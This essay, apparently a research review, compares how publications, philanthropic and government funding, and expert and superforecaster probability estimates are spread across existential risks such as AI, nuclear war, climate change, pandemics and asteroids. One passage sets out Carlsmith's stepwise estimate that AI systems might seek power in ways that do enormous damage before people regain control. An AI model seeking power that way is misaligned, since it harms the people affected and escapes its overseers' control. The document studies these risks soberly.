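Researchers can recognise a hazard without spending much time on it. In *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Rumtin Sepasspour reviewed which hazards the literature usually includes. Jehn and colleagues' summary of the review lists eight: AI, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, near-Earth objects, nuclear weapons, pandemics and supervolcanic eruptions. Three of these concern the environment or war (climate change, ecological collapse and nuclear weapons), although "nuclear weapons" leaves out conventional war.

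The publication count supports a narrower version of the critics' complaint. The field's authors regularly name ecosystem collapse and nuclear war among the greatest dangers but have done little research dedicated to either. The same is true of asteroids, which suggests that naming a risk takes almost no effort and is poor evidence of real interest in it.

Diplomats divide their attention very differently. In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) searched the United Nations Digital Library for discussions of existential risks. Of the 97 mentions they found, 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. The other 30 concerned all other existential risks or existential risks as a category.

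This count supports the view that nuclear war interests people outside the field. But 97 is a very small number for such a large library, and Boyd and Wilson conclude that the UN gives existential risks too little attention. The count also doesn't measure the UN's interest in each subject. The UN has produced far more than 30 documents on climate change, so Boyd and Wilson must have counted only those that discussed a hazard as a threat to civilisation or human survival. Diplomats may discuss nuclear war in those terms more often simply because they have done so since 1945.

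Another official list has different gaps. The International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), written for the United Nations, covers nuclear winter and armed conflict, as well as undramatic hazards such as harmful algal blooms and resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs. Climate change and AI, the two largest single hazards in the field's own literature, appear together in a section on "missing and underrepresented drivers".

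### Dung beetles and human extinction

The best-known count in the debate covers the field as a whole. In a 2013 essay, Bostrom reported that a search of Scopus, a commercial catalogue of academic papers, found 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on "human extinction". He was struck that scholars paid so little attention to extinction compared with less important subjects.

For *Endgame Philosophy*, Schuster and Woods repeated the search in March 2020. They found 2,103 papers on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction, a ratio of about 21 to 1, compared with at least 18 to 1 before. Bostrom's claim still held on its own terms. But Schuster and Woods also found 7,166 papers on genocide, and report a similarly huge amount of research on particular dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and engineered bioweapons. They attribute the apparent shortage to Bostrom's choice of words.

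Their figures also show how unreliable such searches can be. The search for "human extinction" gave 66,809 results in JSTOR, an archive mainly of humanities and social science work. That is 668 times as many as in Scopus, and more than the 43,926 JSTOR results for "genocide". JSTOR probably returned many documents in which the words "human" and "extinction" appear separately. The choice of database could therefore determine whether scholars appear to ignore human extinction or to write about it more than about genocide.

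A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction*, reports a further check with Google Scholar, which gave results similar to Bostrom's for 2012. But its author is suspicious of using search results to measure how much effort goes into a subject.

Even a perfect count of this kind would not reveal a preference for dramatic risks, because it compares publications on extinction with publications on beetles, not publications on different causes of extinction. It can only help show whether extinction as a whole is neglected. Schuster and Woods's reply matters here because someone who prevents a nuclear war may also prevent extinction without using the word "extinction".

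### High warming in climate reports

People who say that the field can safely leave climate change to others assume that climate scientists study its worst outcomes. In *Betting on the best case* (2021), Jehn, Schneider and colleagues tested this assumption on reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They used software to count each mention of a temperature in the fifth assessment report (2013 and 2014) and in the special reports up to 2020. They compared these counts with a 2015 estimate by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman of how likely each level of warming was.

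At a carbon dioxide concentration of 700 parts per million, warming of 3°C or more had about a two-thirds chance but made up just over 10% of temperature mentions. Warming of 6°C or more had a 10% chance but made up less than 1%. More than half of all mentions were of 1.5°C, partly because governments had asked for a special report on that target. The pattern weakened but persisted when the researchers left that report out.

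Many of the mentions of very high temperatures were not about future global warming. One volume mentioned 8°C three times, but one mention was about local warming in the Arctic and another was about the temperature at which salmon thrive. This suggests that the raw counts understate the gap at the top of the range.

The size of the mismatch depends on the assumed concentration of carbon dioxide. At around 450 parts per million, mentions and probabilities roughly agree. The researchers considered a level that low unlikely without radical social and economic change, since the concentration had already passed 410. They also accepted that mentions in IPCC reports are only a rough guide to the underlying research.

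A follow-up, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2022), covered all six rounds of assessment. The first four gave roughly equal space to temperatures above and below 2°C. In the sixth, only 14% of temperature mentions were above 2°C, although governments' existing policies then pointed to warming of 2.5 to 2.9°C by 2100. The authors attribute the shift mainly to the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which governments agreed to limit warming to 2°C and, if possible, 1.5°C.

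Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the method. One, commenting on *Betting on the best case*, pointed out that researchers often name an emissions scenario instead of a temperature. The commenter said that almost all studies of the effects of climate change include RCP8.5, a scenario of very high emissions that implies about 4.3°C of warming. A search for "RCP8.5" would therefore have given the opposite result. Another reader suspected that many mentions of 1.5°C and 2°C merely restate the Paris targets, and proposed checking for nearby phrases such as "policy targets".

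Jehn replied that his group had also counted scenarios, and that mentions of RCP8.5 had risen by only about 10% between the fifth and sixth assessments. That answers the suggestion that growing interest in RCP8.5 had offset the shift in temperatures, but not the main objection, because high warming would still be well covered if most studies already used RCP8.5. The counts establish that the IPCC writes mostly about low temperatures, but they are weaker evidence that scientists neglect high ones. The proposed check on the Paris targets, which nobody has yet carried out, would help to settle the matter.

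If the neglect is real, its likely causes are the reverse of those Kuhlemann describes. Jehn, Schneider and colleagues suggest that climate scientists answer the questions policymakers ask, write by consensus and tend to "err on the side of 'least drama'", partly because opponents have so often accused them of alarmism. Climate scientists, though numerous, could then leave understudied the worst cases, which matter most to anyone concerned with extinction. Existential-risk researchers who studied extreme warming would add to existing work, however many papers there already are on 1.5°C.

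A more recent count partly contradicts the idea that climate science avoids drama. In *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026) used large language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from IPCC technical summaries, the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, and coverage in ten American and British news outlets. At each step, the writers moved towards the more severe end of the evidence but stayed within the ranges that the IPCC accepts. They mainly stressed the larger effects within a range, and almost never picked the worst emissions scenarios. A summary can therefore stress the most serious likely effects of 2°C of warming while hardly mentioning 4°C.

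## Where the money and the researchers go

Budgets cover work that publication counts miss, such as AI research posted only on websites and telescopes that search for dangerous asteroids. AI's share of the money that philanthropists give in the name of existential or global catastrophic risk is even larger than its share of the publications. Governments and businesses spend vastly more than these philanthropists, and on different hazards.

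### Grants from the field's own funders

The field's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. On 1 December 2021 Cremer and Kemp added up the grants in its public database. They found $196 million for risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for other projects on global catastrophic risk. AI accounted for 59% of the total, although they noted that not all of the AI grants concerned existential risk.

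AI's lead has grown since then. Coefficient Giving, in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, reports committing $168 million to AI safety and $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, then $351 million and $65 million in 2025. The 2025 AI commitment alone exceeds all the AI grants that Cremer and Kemp found. AI had about twice as much money as biosecurity in the 2021 tally, but more than five times as much in each of these later years. For 2026 the funder expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, and it had already committed more than $150 million to biosecurity when it published these figures.

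The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, has similar priorities. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025) classifies the 89 organisations that the fund supported that year, based on their websites. About $29.4 million of the $34.2 million went to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity. All other global catastrophic risks together received about $160,000. The author's impression is that earlier rounds included more work on nuclear war. Some organisations had also switched to AI after receiving earlier grants, so part of the change came from the recipients.

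The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* uses public information to list eleven funders of AI safety. Its entries for 2025 add up to about $550 million, or $505 million if Coefficient Giving's own figure replaces the bulletin's higher estimate. The entries for 2026 add up to nearly $1.8 billion. These totals are rough, and both count some money twice because a few of the funders give to one another.

Coefficient Giving attributes the increase to rapid progress in AI and to expert forecasts that systems able to transform society may arrive within a few years. It says it also wants AI safety organisations to be ready for a possible wave of new donations. Its biosecurity grants grew too, more than doubling in 2025.

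### MacArthur's withdrawal from nuclear work

Private money for preventing nuclear war was shrinking in the same years. The MacArthur Foundation, a large American philanthropy, gave $100 million to nuclear work between 2015 and 2020, adding to the $460 million it had already given over three decades (*Nuclear Challenges*). At the end of 2020, it decided to leave the field (*A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*), and it announced the decision in February 2021 (*$21 Million to Support a Stronger More Diverse Nuclear Field*). It set aside about $30 million for final grants and planned to make the last payments at the end of 2023.

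The foundation left after consultants reviewed the programme in 2020. They found that its grantees had helped to reduce nuclear risk but saw no clear path to either of its larger goals, a stable system of nuclear agreements by 2025 and a treaty on weapons-usable material by 2030. Vividness can't explain the decision, since nuclear war was no less vivid in 2020 than in 2015. Kuhlemann's typology might explain some of it, because the programme depended on slow political change that no invention could have replaced. But a poor chance of success is also a sound reason for a funder to support something else.

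Toma (2022) estimated in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* that private funding for nuclear issues was about $47 million a year, including about $15 million from MacArthur. She expected MacArthur's exit to leave a gap of only $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and also funds AI safety, planned to give about $10 million a year. She still considered nuclear security highly neglected.

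The decline seems to have begun before MacArthur's decision. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, lists yearly totals from the database Toma used. They fall from $83.7 million in 2018 to $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. Large multi-year grants can distort such totals, and the figures for the latest years may have been incomplete when they were copied.

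In its final evaluation, *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), MacArthur reported that nearly half of the ten core organisations it supported had found some replacement money, but most still worried about keeping up their work. In *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, grantees told Inside Philanthropy that the nuclear field faced the most acute difficulties of any the foundation was leaving.

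Part of the replacement came from existential-risk funders. In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York announced a joint fund of up to $10.2 million with partners including Longview and Founders Pledge, a charity that runs a fund for global catastrophic risks (*New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced*, 2025). The consortium made its first awards in January 2026, giving $5.44 million to 12 projects (*Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026). On the same day Carnegie announced $8.2 million in grants of its own, including eight that were part of the consortium's round (*$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded*, 2026). The two rounds total about $10.7 million, counting the shared grants once. This is less than MacArthur used to give in a year, though the consortium's members may have made other grants.

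The field funds work on nuclear war, but spends much less on it than on AI. In 2022, Longview planned to direct about $10 million a year to nuclear work. In 2025, it directed over $60 million to AI safety, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

### Staff and applicants

Staff figures are scarcer than funding figures. In the late 2010s, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated in *The case for reducing existential risks* that about 20 people worked full-time on technical AI safety. AI safety funders alone now have more staff than that. The 2026 entries in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to the equivalent of 109 full-time staff at funders, 70 of them at Coefficient Giving.

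The fields are also short of different things. Coefficient Giving says that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its staff time is the main limit on its grants. The nuclear consortium received nearly 500 applications for its 12 awards. Many of the applications may have been weak, but nuclear researchers still seem to lack money more than ideas or people. MacArthur's evaluators heard that women and people of colour who had recently joined the nuclear field were the first to leave, partly because funding was limited.

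### Spending by everyone else

Climate change dominates spending outside the field. World investment in cutting emissions and adapting to warming passed $2 trillion for the first time in 2024 (Climate Policy Initiative, 2026). Donations are a small part of this. *Funding trends 2026* (ClimateWorks, 2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion in 2024 to limit climate change. Foundations supplied $6 billion of that (Packard Foundation, *In Conversation Nancy Lindborg and Helen Mountford*), 30% more than the year before (Menon and Dooley, *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*, 2026).

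NASA, the American space agency, is the main public funder of work on asteroids. Its *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) lists $296.7 million for planetary defence in the 2024 fiscal year. Public money for AI safety is harder to trace. Granted AI's *Congress Saves NASA Science Missions FY2026* reports $55 million for AI standards and safety research at NIST, the US standards agency. Granted AI sells grant-writing software, so its figure is less reliable than one from a budget document.

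The table compares these sums. The middle column covers funders who cite existential or catastrophic risk as their reason for giving, though that column's climate grants come from a separate climate fund.

| Risk | Catastrophic-risk funders | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* and Coefficient Giving: about $500 million in grants, 2025 | Granted AI: $55 million for standards and safety research at NIST, fiscal 2026; companies' own spending not included |
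| Engineered pandemics | Coefficient Giving: $65 million in biosecurity grants, 2025 | 80,000 Hours: about $1 billion for preventing extreme pandemics, a rough estimate from the late 2010s |
| Nuclear war | Toma: about $10 million a year in grants planned by Longview, 2022 | Toma: $47 million a year in philanthropy, 2014–2020, and $63.4 billion a year in US government nuclear spending |
| Climate change | Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report* (2025): nearly $40 million in grants | ClimateWorks: $11.7–18.4 billion in donations, 2024; Climate Policy Initiative: over $2 trillion in all investment, 2024 |
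| Ecosystem loss | No separate figure | No comparable total; some climate spending on land and farming overlaps |
| Asteroids | *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area*: at most part of $160,000 for all other catastrophic risks, 2025 | NASA: $296.7 million for planetary defence, fiscal 2024 |

### Why the rows are hard to compare

The rows cover different activities. Most climate finance is investment in things like power stations and electric cars, and private investors expect a return on much of it. Private finance was $1.27 trillion in 2023, 66% of the total, according to the Policy Center for the New South. A company that builds a solar farm for profit adds to the climate row, whether or not it is trying to reduce the risk of human extinction.

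Spending on solar farms counts as work to prevent extreme warming, because lower emissions make it less likely, but not as research on the worst outcomes. If one ten-thousandth of the $2 trillion paid for research on extreme warming, that would be $200 million, less than half of what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025. The real fraction could be higher or lower, and we can't work it out from the total.

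The nuclear row has a more serious problem, because the $63.4 billion that Toma cites pays for American nuclear forces, and supporters and opponents of deterrence disagree about whether those forces make a catastrophe less likely. Counting that money as spending to prevent nuclear war is a little like counting the cost of building AI systems as spending on AI safety. 80,000 Hours used a narrower category, nuclear security, and guessed that the world spent between $1 billion and $10 billion a year on it.

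"AI safety" is a broad label. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, expects to give about $250 million in 2026, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, and its interests include the effects of AI on young people. Macroscopic Ventures, another funder, supports work on the welfare of AI systems. Coefficient Giving recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which measures progress in AI and studies its economics. This work may help prevent a catastrophe, but much of it would be worthwhile to someone who thought extinction impossible. Funding categories also overlap, since the OpenAI Foundation counts biosecurity as part of its AI programme and Carnegie funds research on how AI affects nuclear risk.

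Annual totals can also mislead. Coefficient Giving reports the money it commits, so a grant for several years of work can appear in a single year. Expensive equipment similarly distorts NASA's totals. One telescope, NEO Surveyor, accounted for 86% of the planetary defence budget in 2024, and Congress gave it $300 million for 2026, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. NASA's plan showed the whole planetary defence budget falling to $81 million in 2028, after the most expensive work on the telescope. Asteroids received over four times as much from NASA in 2024 as biosecurity received from Coefficient Giving in 2025, but the difference reflects the price of space telescopes more than how much people worry about each hazard.

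### Whether outside money reverses the imbalance

Outside existential-risk research, far more money goes to climate change than to AI safety, the reverse of the imbalance within the field. Total climate finance was about 4,000 times the philanthropic money for AI safety. A fairer comparison is with foundations alone, which gave climate work about 12 times as much in 2024 as funders gave AI safety in 2025. That gap is closing, and will shrink to little more than three to one if climate giving stays level and the bulletin's forecasts for 2026 are right.

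The comparison with engineered pandemics is closer. 80,000 Hours estimated in the late 2010s that the world spent about $1 billion a year on preventing extreme pandemics, roughly 100 times the $10 million it spent on AI safety research. AI safety grants have since grown about fiftyfold, and the 2026 forecasts would take them past $1 billion. But the pandemic estimate predates COVID-19, so it can't establish which area now receives more. The growth in AI safety funding weakens the original argument that people should choose AI because nobody else was working on it. 80,000 Hours wrote that it might switch to another problem if total spending on existential risks rose a hundredfold.

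Asteroids also reverse the pattern. The field spends almost nothing on them, while NASA spends hundreds of millions of dollars on this dramatic hazard, which is very unlikely to end humanity. NASA has other good reasons to look for asteroids, since one far too small to threaten the species could still destroy a city. Even so, NASA's budget is a better example than the field's of money going to dramatic risks. The figures for ecosystem loss are too poor to support a conclusion either way.

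Private donors outside the field also favour AI safety over work on nuclear war. Philanthropists gave AI safety about ten times as much in 2025 as they had given nuclear issues in an average year between 2014 and 2020. When government money is included, nuclear issues receive more than AI safety if arsenals count as protection, or if the 80,000 Hours estimate for nuclear security is even roughly right. However, much of that government spending does not help estimate how many people would survive a nuclear war. One of the 12 awards in the consortium's January 2026 round was $491,000 for a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison to model the effects of such a war.

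## How probable experts and forecasters judge each risk

AI safety receives ten times as much private money as nuclear issues, which would be reasonable by the test of expected harm if AI were about ten times as dangerous. Nobody has observed human extinction, so most of the probabilities come from asking people what they think. The answers vary with who is asked and whether the question is about extinction or a lesser catastrophe.

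### Early estimates from Oxford

In 2002, Bostrom ranked sudden disasters using his own judgement, with runaway global warming last, and offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion. He meant a self-reinforcing process like the one that may have heated Venus to about 450°C, so readers can infer little from its low rank about three or four degrees of warming on Earth. He left out biodiversity loss because he thought it too unlikely to wipe out humanity. He put resource depletion and ecological destruction in a separate category of disasters that people survive but never recover from, which he considered much less probable overall than sudden extinction. He gave no figures for individual hazards, but thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%.

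Six years later, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported figures for each hazard from an informal poll of people at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. The table shows the median of their best guesses for the probability of each disaster before 2100.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
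| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The participants thought wars of all kinds were nearly as likely as AI to cause extinction, and six times as likely to kill a billion people. For superintelligence, the median estimate was 5% for both outcomes, so they apparently expected a superintelligence that killed a billion people to go on and kill everyone. For nuclear war, the median was 10% for a billion deaths and 1% for extinction, which implies that they expected humanity to survive most nuclear wars on that scale.

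Climate change is missing because Sandberg and Bostrom did not ask about it. Their survey had two rows for nanotechnology but none for the environment, and several participants added climate disasters and ecological or resource crises to the list. The omission may also have affected the other answers through unpacking bias, the tendency to give a danger a higher total probability when it is divided into named parts.

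Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat the results cautiously. They had ignored blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they suspected that the availability heuristic had influenced the rest. Nanotechnology weapons tied with AI for the highest median, yet researchers in the field now publish little about them. A high median from a group of interested people therefore does not guarantee that a risk will still seem important later.

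The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known set of estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). For the next hundred years, he put the chance of existential catastrophe at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. His total for all causes was 1 in 6. He therefore rated the risk from AI a hundred times as high as the risk from either nuclear war or climate change, a much larger gap than the Oxford participants had estimated between AI and nuclear war.

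Bostrom, Sandberg and Ord all worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and had discussed these questions with one another for years. Their agreement that AI is among the greatest dangers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a much more careful exercise from June to October 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record of forecasting short-range political and economic questions. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their forecasts. The organisers paid for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

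It is difficult to pay people for accuracy when the answer will not be known until 2100, so for distant dates the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. This method, called reciprocal scoring, gives participants a reason to think carefully, but they can score well by understanding the other participants without understanding the hazard.

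The next table compares the superforecasters' median forecasts with Ord's estimates, using figures compiled by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. A catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means a population below 5,000. Ord's figures, in the last column, run to 2120 and include permanent losses that leave people alive, so they should be somewhat higher for these reasons alone.

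| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100, superforecasters | Existential catastrophe by 2120, Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 16.67% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. In 2008, the Oxford participants also thought nuclear war more likely than AI to kill a billion people, but less likely to cause extinction. Which of the two ranks higher therefore depends on whether the ranking is of global catastrophic or existential risk.

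Whether nuclear war or AI ranks higher by expected deaths this century depends partly on how many people a survivable catastrophe would kill. If a catastrophe short of extinction kills 10% of eight billion people, the smallest toll that qualifies, the superforecasters' medians imply about 37 million expected deaths from nuclear war and 44 million from AI. Wars that humanity survives account for 31 million of the nuclear deaths, while extinction accounts for 30 million of the AI deaths. If the survivable catastrophes killed 20% instead, nuclear war would overtake AI, by 69 million to 58 million. Models of the harm from a nuclear war therefore matter as much to this comparison as opinions about AI.

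The experts were more worried than the superforecasters. Their median estimate for extinction from AI was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. For extinction from nuclear war it was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). Both groups therefore considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to end humanity. They disagreed far more about how dangerous the century is than about the relative size of these two threats.

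If extinction is what matters, a ratio of five to one justifies giving more attention to AI, but it is far smaller than Ord's hundred to one and half the tenfold gap in private money. The forecasts are too uncertain for that twofold difference to prove much, and they don't measure how much good the money would do.

The largest gap in these estimates is the risk of extinction from climate change. The tournament included questions on temperature and clean energy, but the published comparison of extinction risks has no figure for climate. The superforecasters put extinction from all causes at 1%, about half a percentage point more than their figures for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters combined. Climate change could account for some or none of the difference, because the organisers asked about the total separately and medians need not add up. Among these estimates, only Bostrom's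 ranking and Ord's judgement support the claim that AI is a greater extinction risk than climate change, and both come from within the field.

### How participants would divide money and researchers

The tournament's organisers also asked where more effort should go. Participants divided an extra $10,000 among the risks, and then the time of 100 new researchers. In another question, they divided $50 billion as if the world were spending nothing on preventing catastrophe.

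Both groups gave AI the largest share in every case but one. When asked the $50 billion question after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second. Hadshar and the institute suggest that these forecasters thought AI safety was underfunded in 2022 but deserved less money in total than nuclear risk. If so, they might answer differently now, because AI safety grants have since grown several times over and a major nuclear funder has left the field.

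### Who gives the estimates

A survey of experts can reproduce the opinions that drew them to the field, and the tournament had this problem. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from its report quoted by another reader. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an account of the tournament's results on pathogens, adds that the organisers recruited some experts because they studied existential risk, so the experts were not a representative sample of specialists in biological threats.

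The participants who stayed to the end may have been even less typical. A commenter on the announcement notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that the experts who took part were unusually open to strange ideas. Nobody tested their personalities, so this is a guess.

The similar ratios of AI to nuclear risk give some reason to doubt that the experts were especially drawn to AI, since such a bias should have raised their estimate for AI more than their estimate for nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave high figures for AI tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which suggests general pessimism. But the institute took the AI median from AI experts and the nuclear median from nuclear experts. Each group may have overrated the risk in its own field, and the two exaggerations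 would cancel out in the ratio.

Overrating also has limits. The biological experts put the chance of a catastrophe from natural pathogens at 0.85%, slightly below the superforecasters' 1%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, found another sign of bias. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Four months of argument, with financial rewards for persuading others, hardly changed either side's views. Karger and colleagues think participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely when the dates were too distant for events to prove them wrong. This could explain why both the sceptics and the worried were stubborn.

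In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes a later project that gave 22 people from the two extremes more time for discussion. One group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25% and the other at 0.1%. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and learned to describe each other's arguments well, but their estimates barely converged. Even learning the answer to the most informative question that could be settled by 2030 would be expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

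The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause a very bad outcome within the next thousand years. Such outcomes included extinction, and the loss of half the population together with a large fall in well-being. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at almost all economically important mental work by 2100. Much of their disagreement was about how soon the danger would come, so a sceptic could think that AI receives too much attention today without thinking the danger absurd.

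The superforecasters are the best evidence that AI's high rank does not depend on the field's own members. Few had ties to effective altruism, few changed their minds during the tournament, and they still considered AI the most likely of the listed causes of extinction. However, they are not fully independent. Hadshar and the institute note that superforecasters are a small social group who often discuss forecasts with each other. Like everyone else, they have also seen films about hostile machines, and even people with no career at stake can find a vivid scenario easier to believe.

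Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of every risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for superforecasters as a whole. Among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, it was 0.24%. If this skill indicates good judgement about the future, the headline figures are too high. But it may only indicate familiarity with superforecasters, who predicted each other's views better than the experts did.

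### How researchers arrive at the numbers

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) collected 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. It rated each method on rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness to policymakers. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion without direct reference to a model or data.

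Beard and colleagues rated individual opinion low to medium for rigour, very low for its treatment of uncertainty and high for ease of use. They think its ease of use helps explain its popularity. They also found that existential-risk researchers frequently cite poorly made estimates when better ones exist. Questionable figures affect natural hazards as well as dramatic new technologies. For supervolcanoes, the field often repeats an estimate that volcanologists tend to find pessimistic.

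For hazards with a historical record, such as asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions, researchers can count past events and work out an average rate. For a disaster that has never happened, they can sometimes multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to it. The chance of a pandemic starting in a laboratory, for instance, is roughly the chance that a worker becomes infected multiplied by the chance that containment then fails and the disease spreads.

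These calculations can look more objective than they are. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the danger from experiments that make influenza more transmissible or virulent, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Records of past disasters may also understate how often very severe events occur, because if a catastrophe had killed our ancestors, nobody would be here to count it. And the most severe catastrophes have never happened, as Baum points out in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*.

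For AI, some researchers have made their opinions easier to inspect by dividing them into steps. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whose estimate Hadshar and the institute include in their comparison, asked about events by 2070:

- that people could afford to build AI systems capable of planning and acting strategically (65%);
- that they would have strong incentives to do so (80%);
- that building safe systems would be much harder than building attractive but dangerous ones (40%);
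- that some of these systems would then seek power in ways that did enormous damage (65%).

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have occurred. Multiplying them gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65, or about 14%. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe lower, at 5%, because people might still regain control. Readers who think the third step is less likely can change that number and see the effect. The inputs are still opinions, and opinions about AI vary enormously. The same comparison includes James Fodor's estimate of a 0.0005% chance of extinction from AI by 2120, which is 20,000 times smaller than Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe.

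Even the wording of a question can produce a gap of this kind. The tournament's organisers also surveyed the public and found that people's estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when they were asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they were asked for percentages. That is enough to turn 1 in 20 into 1 in 20 million. An employee of the institute, replying to the announcement's readers in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on experts with settled views and on superforecasters used to probabilities, but had no measurement of how much smaller. The ranking of hazards may be the same in either format, as long as every question uses the same one, but the absolute figures deserve little trust.

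Forecasters may also give AI a higher probability than other hazards partly because of the shortage of data that Cremer and Kemp complained about, which leaves them free to choose high figures. But a dangerous new technology would have no track record, so the lack of data does not show that the estimate is too high.

Beard and colleagues recommend structured methods that combine many opinions, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, see each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The 2022 tournament followed similar principles. It did not reduce disagreement about the size of the danger from AI, but it let outsiders check some of the participants' other predictions.

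### What the forecasters got wrong

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The organisers report in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) that both groups underestimated progress in AI. Across four tests of AI ability, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

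This suggests that the superforecasters' low estimate of AI risk depended partly on a mistaken view of the technology. Among the superforecasters who also answered a survey after the tournament, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% in the tournament to 1% in the survey, which asked them to assume that machines able to replace human labour fully would arrive by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption. Someone who now thinks such machines will arrive sooner should raise the superforecasters' figure, perhaps by a factor of four. Higher estimates of AI's abilities would also put the estimated risk from AI further above that from nuclear war, unless they raised the risk of nuclear war too.

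The forecasters were also too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, a small fraction of either group's forecast. These errors suggest that cutting emissions may be harder than the participants believed, which is a reason to worry more about climate change. However, hydrogen prices are not direct evidence about whether warming could cause extinction.

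The people who made the best short-range forecasts did not agree about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zbetween accuracy on the settled questions and beliefs about long-term risks. The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that continued existing trends. We therefore cannot use accuracy so far to judge whether 3% or 0.38% is the better estimate.

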